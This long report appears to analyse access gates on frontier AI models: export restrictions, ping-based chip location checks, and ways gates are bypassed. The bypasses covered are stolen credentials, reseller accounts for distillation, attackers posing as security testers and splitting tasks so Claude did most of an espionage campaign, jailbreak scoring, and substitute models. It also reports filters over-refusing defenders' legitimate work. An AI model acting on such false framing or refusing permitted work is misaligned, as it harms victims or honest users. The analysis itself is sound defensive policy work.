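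Nationality was also a poor basis for the restriction, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. Even if Anthropic could have applied the order exactly as written, malicious US citizens could still have used the jailbreak, while foreign defenders would have lost access. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The order probably took this form because the available legal tool was export law, which deals with foreigners.

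Some observers suspected another motive. Kahn reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which then declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the later order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. The Amazon report and the AISI results are enough to explain why officials acted, but not why the letter contained so little.

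On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. An organisation's location is far easier to check than each user's nationality, and Anthropic had already vetted its Glasswing partners. It is unclear whether foreign employees of those organisations also regained access. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The classifier applied to every user, regardless of nationality. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

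### Checking distance by signal delay

One geographical fact has a check that doesn't depend on documents or databases. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A signal that goes out and comes back within a millisecond can therefore have reached a machine at most 150 km away. In optical fibre, light travels about a third more slowly, and the limit is about 100 km. For a round trip of t milliseconds,

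greatest possible distance = 150 km × t (any signal), or 100 km × t (fibre).

The check needs a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the machine a random challenge, which the machine signs with a secret key. Because the challenge is random, the machine can't prepare its answer early, and a closer machine can't answer in its place without the key. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion and detours only add time.

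IAPS works through an example with a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, about 400 km away. Signals between data centres in the two cities take 4.665 milliseconds each way, or 9.33 for the round trip. The chip can then be at most

100 km × 9.33 = 933 km

from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km away, so the reply rules it out. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shanghai, the round trip would take 48.48 milliseconds and the limit would grow to 4,848 km. That circle contains much of China as well as all of Japan. The result doesn't prove that the chip has left Japan, but its owner can no longer prove that it hasn't, and regulators would have a reason to investigate.

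The first result depends on the signal travelling through fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster, and at the full speed of light a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds allows about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. IAPS doubts that such links would be practical for cheating, because switching between fibre and radio adds delay, but it suggests basing the limit on the full speed of light if the problem becomes serious. A landmark in Tokyo would help more, because if the chip answered it in 2 milliseconds, the chip would be within 300 km of Tokyo even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light.

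With several landmarks, the machine must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to rented cloud machines, since a customer can't simply trust the region a provider names. Its method uses public measurement servers with known positions as landmarks, so the customer doesn't need to build a network of them.

A slow reply gives almost no information about location. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. In 356 milliseconds, a signal could travel through fibre to a point 35,600 km away and back, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Any round trip above 200 milliseconds is therefore compatible with every location on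 Earth.

If the service blocks only users whom it can show to be in a forbidden country, someone there can get in by delaying their replies. Requiring users to prove that they are in a permitted country resists this cheating, but it will also refuse some honest people with slow satellite connections.

Other methods use delays to estimate where a machine probably is, instead of setting an outer limit. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) notes that such estimates can be accurate to a few hundred metres. The estimates are easier to distort than an outer limit, because a cheat can shift them by delaying only some replies. Attackers can also target the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which an adversary who controlled a third of them moved the estimated position by about 700 km.

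Even a perfect delay check locates only the machine that responds, and the user may be somewhere else. Someone in Shanghai can rent a computer in Osaka and operate it remotely, and the computer will respond promptly to the landmark because it is in Osaka. The check therefore suits machines that stay in one place, such as the servers of an approved laboratory, far better than people with laptops. It also doesn't establish nationality or ownership. The engineer in the Chicago hotel, for example, would pass a US location check.

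### Tracking AI chips

Most work on delay checks concerns AI chips. Restrictions on a hosted model do little to stop a group with enough chips to train its own model or run one with downloadable weights. The US has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, but by one estimate more than 450,000 were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre.

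Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared five ways to locate exported chips, including video inspections and satellite positioning. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks, which they call ping-based verification, met all four conditions. Satellite positioning is precise, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals and that they may not reach chips inside a data centre. Feldgoise's team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

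Inspections can also be fooled by replica servers without working chips, which could not answer a signed ping. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

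Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chipmakers' profits. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips.

A chip in a crate can't respond to the checks, though, so nobody would notice a diversion until the chip went into service or failed to appear. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its secret key and use it elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead of a key. Their method was up to 100% accurate in small tests.

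A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for a US company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Anthropic had the same problem with subsidiaries in Singapore, and solving it here also requires evidence about ownership and customers. Location checks are still more useful than the article's title suggests, because they would make it riskier to move chips into China, but they would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

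The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked for confirmation.

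The Chip Security Act may require less tracking than its opponents fear. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Commerce could choose pings or settle for periodic audits. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for an audit they expect, and the alleged Super Micro scheme supports the objection. According to *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, an earlier text also said that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing in the chips. Without those features, a chip that turned up in the wrong country would prompt an investigation but continue to work.

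The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senate leaders planned to add it, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills. These are probably the same three, but Congress had not enacted them as of 5 December.

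## How gates are bypassed, and what monitoring catches

Location checks are not the only part of a gate with weak points. Some people borrow an unlock that belongs to someone else, or invent an identity or a purpose. Others trick the model, or turn to a different model that has no gate. The remedy depends on which part has failed:

| Bypass | What fails | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access | The unlock reaches someone other than the approved user | Stronger sign-in, for contractors as well as customers |
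| False accounts and resellers | The identity check, if there is one | Checks on suspicious accounts, and bans on whole networks |
| False purpose | The developer accepts a claim without evidence | Evidence from outside the conversation |
| Abuse by an approved user | The decision to approve | Monitoring and withdrawal |
| Jailbreak | The default lock | Better classifiers and a fast response to new techniques |
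| Substitute model | Nothing, because the attacker never meets the gate | Similar safeguards on other hosted models; none for published weights |

### Borrowed access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

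Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the group's story, so outsiders very probably used the model.

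According to a source whom Bloomberg did not name, the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and found Mythos with the help of data from a breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. There is no known public account of how the investigation ended.

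The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work to escape notice. If that is true, monitoring for harmful requests would not have detected the group, and only a check on who was sending the requests could have. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's members wouldn't have helped either, because the credentials belonged to a contractor's employee.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The earlier formula for seat limits supports this. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of their access, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. A leak to a few hobbyists is poor evidence, however, for Lindner's inference that China must already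 have the model.

Contractors who test a restricted model therefore need the same hardware keys and network limits as its approved users. Criminals have already tried to gain access through testing contractors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole its API keys and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group's stated goal was to access a then-unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, but all failed.

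Thieves more often take the keys of ordinary customers, who sometimes expose them by accident in public code. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the records showed it as the user.

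None of these keys gave access to a restricted model. If one had, the seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's cyber programme would have cut the three weeks to one week at most. The limit would have been less effective against the hacktivist, who switched between several keys. Still, a provider can cancel a stolen API key, which is impossible with a leaked key that unlocks capabilities in published weights.

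### False accounts and resellers

Distillation, which uses one model's answers to train another, takes more accounts than anyone could easily borrow. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or only about 700 exchanges per account. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

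These accounts get around the country and ownership rules that bar Chinese companies from Claude. They can also get around the default lock without anyone asking a forbidden question. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can give a model dangerous biology or cybersecurity skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The copy doesn't inherit the safeguards, so whoever runs it can use those skills without passing through a gate.

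By September, Anthropic had attributed much larger campaigns to Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
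| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and all the counts are Anthropic's own. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI has complained too, telling a committee of Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

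All the distillation campaigns targeted models that anyone can sign up for. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which suggests that vetting works well against them. Copying a model requires thousands of accounts, and few organisations could pass a business check under thousands of names.

The cost of keeping a network of false accounts running is roughly

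daily cost = N × c / T,

where N is the number of accounts, c the cost of setting one up, and T the number of days it lasts before the developer bans it. With invented figures of $5 per account and ten days, a network of 20,000 accounts costs $10,000 a day, which a large company could easily afford. If an identity check raised the cost to $50 and faster detection cut the lifetime to two days, the same network would cost $500,000 a day.

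When an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. It also tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together, but this may stop the organisation only briefly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

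In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, startups and security research programmes because fraudsters had exploited these routes most. A programme for trusted researchers can therefore weaken the system if its check is easier to pass than the ordinary check.

Identity checks can also fail when the document is genuine. In a separate fraud, the group that wanted an unreleased Claude model lured people into completing real identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. A live selfie doesn't prevent this if the victim takes it willingly.

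Resellers sell access to scientists as well as to AI companies. The platform behind the chikungunya request described earlier served researchers in regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

### False purpose

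In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators posed as security testers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them.

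The operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

The claim existed only in the conversation, so Claude had nothing to check it against. A gate gives such statements no weight and requires evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic's current rules for simulated attacks would have required the documents described earlier. That would stop a bluff, but a state can run a real security firm to meet the requirement.

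Some attackers also have real credentials. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as university students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security role at another. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the affiliate had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of reporting flaws is weaker evidence of good intent than it seemed, because the same person can collect bounties from a company and extort it.

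In biology, a sincere statement of purpose can still mislead. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist would pass any test of honesty. The scientists in Anthropic's own cases were less open. One told Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports for a national programme, though Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

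The classifiers on those models blocked little of the toxin work because they covered only known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in such research, and that advanced biological capabilities are safe to offer only through trusted access programmes. The Soviet example suggests that even those programmes need evidence about the institution and its sponsors, since an individual scientist may not know what the work is for.

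### Abuse by approved users

No approved member of a cyber or biology access programme is publicly known to have deliberately used an unlocked model to cause harm. In its review of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. The nearest case is the contractor's employee who reportedly helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview, but that person was not reported to be a member of Glasswing, and the outsiders did no known damage.

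This is mildly reassuring, but a public case requires somebody to notice the abuse and then disclose it. If each abuser has a chance s of becoming a public case, the chance of hearing nothing about k abusers is

(1 − s)ᵏ.

Suppose there are ten cases of abuse. If half of all cases become public, the chance that none of the ten does is about 0.1%, so the lack of public cases would be good evidence that there are fewer than ten. If only a tenth become public, the chance is 35%, and the evidence is weak. The lower rate seems more realistic, because a tester's logs contain clients' secrets and a developer has commercial reasons to deal with a bad customer quietly. The programmes are also young, and Anthropic's present tier for simulated attacks opened only in October 2026.

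### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Nobody has a safeguard that stops every jailbreak. The think tank CNAS (2026) says that "jailbreaks are not going away". Anthropic aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Participants in a bug bounty for Fable 5 spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Since some jailbreaks will always exist, developers and governments need to know which ones matter. On 30 June 2026, as the government lifted the controls it had imposed after the Amazon report, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

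| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

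The Amazon technique scores low on capability gain because weaker models found the same flaws, so its overall score should be low almost regardless of the other scores. A technique that is easy, widely known and useful for many tasks adds no danger if every free model already does those tasks. If a developer added the four scores, such a technique could rank above a difficult one that unlocks Mythos's ability to build exploits. Capability gain should therefore limit the total, just as H in the earlier condition for unlocking counts only added harm.

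Discoverability also differs from the other criteria because it can change overnight. A jailbreak that only one researcher knows scores low until the researcher posts it. A developer that waits for the score to rise will start repairs too late, so it should probably treat a serious jailbreak as public from the day somebody reports it.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. CNAS recommends a similar system in government, in which the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month, and the government would collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. With such a process,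 officials in June might have tested Amazon's technique on weaker models before they acted.

### Substitute models

An attacker may not need the locked model. The nearest substitute is often an older model from the same company. A researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all the planning on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had helped mainly with clerical tasks, data analysis and study design. The classifiers reduced the help the researcher received but did not stop the project.

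Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, did something similar. Before it released its GLM-5.3 model, it tried to copy the cyber capabilities of leading US models, starting with Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which they judged less well protected. Opus 4.6 has no classifiers that block cyber requests. Developers can address the use of their older models as substitutes by extending their safeguards to those models or retiring them, but they can't control a competitor's weaker safeguards.

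Published weights can substitute for a restricted model, and no company can withdraw them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was the best downloadable model for cyber work and matched the scores of the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. In general capability, Epoch AI puts the average lag behind closed models since January 2026 at four months.

The lag before downloadable models catch up roughly limits how long a gate protects a given level of capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so a lag of 6–7 months would end in October or November. For Mythos 5, released on 9 June, it would end between early December 2026 and early January 2027. After that, refusing someone the original model prevents little harm, because they can use a downloadable model that is about as capable and that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

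These dates are approximate, since an index combines many skills and a model can match another's score without matching its best exploits. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, but a company that tries to copy closed models before each release may shorten the lag. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities than for general ones. Cyber safeguards may have slowed the copying, as Zhipu's trouble with Fable suggests, or developers of open models may have put less effort into security skills.

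Gates are useful even if comparable downloadable models appear within months, because developers keep releasing stronger models and each new one is protected for a time. But defenders have to use that time to repair flaws. Glasswing's members found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them, and once a comparable downloadable model appears, anyone who runs it can find the flaws that are still open. A developer also gains little by spending three months vetting a defender for a capability that will be freely available in six.

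### Retention, review and withdrawal

Monitoring is meant to catch people whom the checks let through. Anthropic expanded its monitoring with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by requiring that all traffic on models of that class or above be kept for 30 days, including traffic through cloud providers. Anthropic says that it won't train models on the data, that it logs all human access, and that it deletes almost everything after 30 days.

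Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so the company needs to store them. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance tools. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions.

A calculation shows what memory adds. Suppose the odds that a project is malicious are 1 to 10,000, and that each of its requests is twice as likely to come from a malicious project as from a legitimate one. One request raises the odds to 1 to 5,000, which is far too low to act on. If the requests count as independent evidence, 14 of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁴, or 16,384:

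16,384 / 10,000 ≈ 1.6.

The project is now more likely to be malicious than not. If the system keeps no record of earlier requests, the odds of malice never rise above 1 to 5,000. If the attacker spreads the 14 requests over seven accounts, the odds for each account reach only 1 to 2,500 unless the developer links the accounts. The attacker can also spread the requests over time. At one request a week, a 30-day window holds at most five, and the odds stay near 1 to 313. The window therefore suits cyberattacks better than biology, where a project may take many months.

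Automated systems do most of the searching, and people then confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic decides for each kind of cyber request whether Fable should allow, monitor or block it. Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and staff investigations.

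Members of Anthropic's cyber programme must accept data retention and human review by default. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Narrowing is useful when the evidence is ambiguous, because a firm that has strayed outside its approved work can keep its defensive tools during an investigation.

Withdrawing access is often too slow to prevent the first attack. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign and banned accounts as it found them, while the fastest attack on the Zero Energy test network took a little over five hours. A ban does more to prevent the next attack, especially when the attacker is a vetted customer. The biology reseller replaced its accounts within days, but an expelled testing firm would need a new company, a year of registration and new evidence of skill.

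### Customers who allow no retention

Many companies had bought AI services on the condition of zero data retention, meaning the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. The June rule conflicted with that condition. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold records that only certain people may see, and a company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts.

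The developers have reason to worry about exceptions. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention, but a developer can't use results that record only blocked requests to find a pattern among the requests that passed.

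OpenAI previewed its answer, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can take action, but its staff don't see the content unless the customer shares it, for example in an appeal. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

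Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the design, which Anthropic worked out with more than 100 companies, including large US banks. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of it for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Flags go straight to the customer's own staff for review.

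That works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know that someone has stolen its key, and its security team can tell faster than Anthropic whether a strange request came from a real employee. But a front company would receive the warning about its own attack. OpenAI's design is better in that case because OpenAI gets a signal too, but a category and a severity are weak evidence for expelling anyone. An approved penetration tester, for example, could trigger an alert for exploit development by doing permitted work. OpenAI would need to know the target, which is in the content it can't see.

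As of early December 2026, Anthropic's system was still not generally available. Until it is, eligible companies can use Fable without retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the 30-day rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of flags, so Anthropic's cyber programme unlocks models there only for organisations that are exempt from retention, which are the customers Anthropic can observe least.

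### What monitoring can and cannot see

Monitoring works best against bypasses that need many requests. Alibaba's copying peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or more than 850 per account. Anthropic could connect campaigns of this kind through shared network addresses, payment methods and timing. Searching for a jailbreak also tends to leave a record of blocked attempts. The 2025 espionage group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human tester could work by hand. But heavy automated use is becoming normal for honest security teams, so speed alone will soon be little help in telling attackers from them.

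Small, quiet misuse is much harder to find. The people who reached Mythos Preview reportedly did so little of interest that their requests could have come from any employee. A jailbreak that works the first time leaves no failed attempts for monitors to detect. An approved tester's requests are the same whether or not the contract covers the server they are attacking.

A developer also cannot see work that happens outside its own systems. A weapons group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and by the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude. The biology platform used more permissive models for the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic therefore saw mostly editing and software work, while another provider received the questions that would have raised an alarm. To find such a project, developers have to compare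 what they see. Anthropic says it shared its findings with the other affected laboratories, but sharing between developers cannot cover a model that the platform runs on its own computers.

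## Who is refused, and who decides

When access controls block an honest user, that person usually switches to a weaker model or gives up, and hardly anyone hears about it, whereas an attacker who gets through may end up in a threat report. Some of the best figures on this problem come from Anthropic, which has reported how often the filters on Claude Fable 5 intervene, but they are easy to misread.

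### What a 5% average leaves out

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions had at least one fallback. That figure includes sessions in which the classifier was right, and it covers biology and distillation as well as cybersecurity. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, though some people have since quoted it as one. The share of all sessions with a mistaken cyber block must be below 5%.

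For people who work in security, the share can be much higher. A group that accounts for 3% of all sessions could get a fallback in 90% of them and add only

0.03 × 0.90 = 2.7%

to the average. Lawyers and billing programmers, who almost never trigger the filters, would keep the total under 5%.

The classifier's design makes this concentration likely. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic built it to block offensive cyber tasks in general, including reconnaissance and moving between machines inside a network. Someone investigating a break-in has to discuss the same things. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often than 5% of the time, and that terms as ordinary as "CVE" frequently caused a fallback. The practitioner gave no rate, and testers choose their own prompts, but the result is what one would expect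 from the design.

Because attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks come from honest people. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 10% of legitimate ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it blocks about one malicious request and 100 legitimate ones.

### The June increase and the September cut

The classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June caused extra false positives, some of which affected programmers who don't do security work. Anthropic didn't say how many more there would be.

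In September, the summary in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claimed 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version. The fuller explanation is that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average, and interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives. Part of the reduction also comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously blocked on purpose. Users benefit either way, but the figure doesn't mean that the classifier became 60% better at recognising harmless requests.

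The 60% cut is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, presumably including the June classifier. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, only 40% below the level at launch. Anthropic confirms in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the model produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but adds that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

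Some security workers gained much more than others. Programmers can now use Fable to check source code for flaws. Requests for penetration testing, exploit development and scanning compiled programs still go to an Opus model, so a professional tester without an unlock may have noticed little change.

### Defenders' own accounts

In April 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a red-teamer who had asked Claude Code about the settings for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how the red-teamer applied to the Cyber Verification Program and got approval a few days later. Ransomware was supposed to remain blocked, but Opus 4.7 wrote some in Helton's test after the approval. This is one person's experience with an older model and an older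 version of the programme, but it shows that access controls can be too strict and too loose for the same user. Complaints about refusals are therefore not evidence that the controls keep attackers out.

By August, Axios was reporting that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it accepted that the model might refuse legitimate work.

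The best-known case is Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reports that two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". Falling back to a weaker model reduces the effect of Fable's blocks for most users, but it doesn't help when the weaker model also refuses.

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, on the asymmetry between an attacker with no usage restrictions and a victim whose investigation was blocked. That asymmetry arose because OpenAI had loosened its models for a test. The case is therefore weak evidence that criminals can get the same freedom from a hosted model, although they can get it from downloadable ones.

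Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines, and to vet it before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in-house. Following this advice takes spare computing power and engineers, which a small clinic probably doesn't have. Such a clinic is also unlikely to have applied for an unlock in advance.

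### Failing a check without being a risk

An honest user can sometimes get past a filter by rewording the request. A failed identity or employment check is harder to fix, and the user may have failed it for reasons unrelated to any danger they pose.

Independent researchers have the clearest complaint. Someone who works alone can't join Anthropic's tier for simulated attacks, even with twenty credited vulnerabilities, while a new recruit to an approved company's red team can. Small firms can be refused for similar reasons. A one-person consultancy founded six months ago is too new and has too few certified testers to qualify, unless it already has a credited discovery or an accreditation in its own name.

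Document requirements exclude other people. Anthropic requires a physical identity document, so a refugee who fled without papers may fail verification even if their colleagues know them well. A researcher whose passport is at an embassy awaiting a visa may also fail.

Organisations outside the United States have often had to wait for access, though a Danish power company has as much reason to protect its network as an American one. When Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, it went only to a set of US organisations, as the restored Mythos 5 had, while Anthropic worked with the government to include foreign partners.

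A check that excludes honest members of a group can also make the group look more dangerous than it is. Suppose company employees and independent researchers are equally likely to be malicious, and that 10% of the malicious applicants in each group pass. If 95% of the honest employees pass but only 40% of the honest independents do, the check multiplies the odds of malice by

0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105 for employees, and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 for independents.

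An approved independent is then more than twice as likely to be malicious as an approved employee. A developer that looked only at its approved users might decide that independents need even stricter checks, although its own check created the difference.

Selection by invitation can leave out organisations that nobody considers a risk. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* cites Axios for this and adds that the National Security Agency was already using the model and that the White House was working on a version for other agencies. The administration's dispute with Anthropic may have contributed, but that is a guess.

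Anthropic had not published a full list of Glasswing's members, and OpenAI declined to name the first organisations with full access to Astra's cyber abilities. There is good reason for secrecy, because a public list would show thieves whose accounts to steal. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a company chose its partners by need or by their value as customers.

### The dispute over Glasswing's findings

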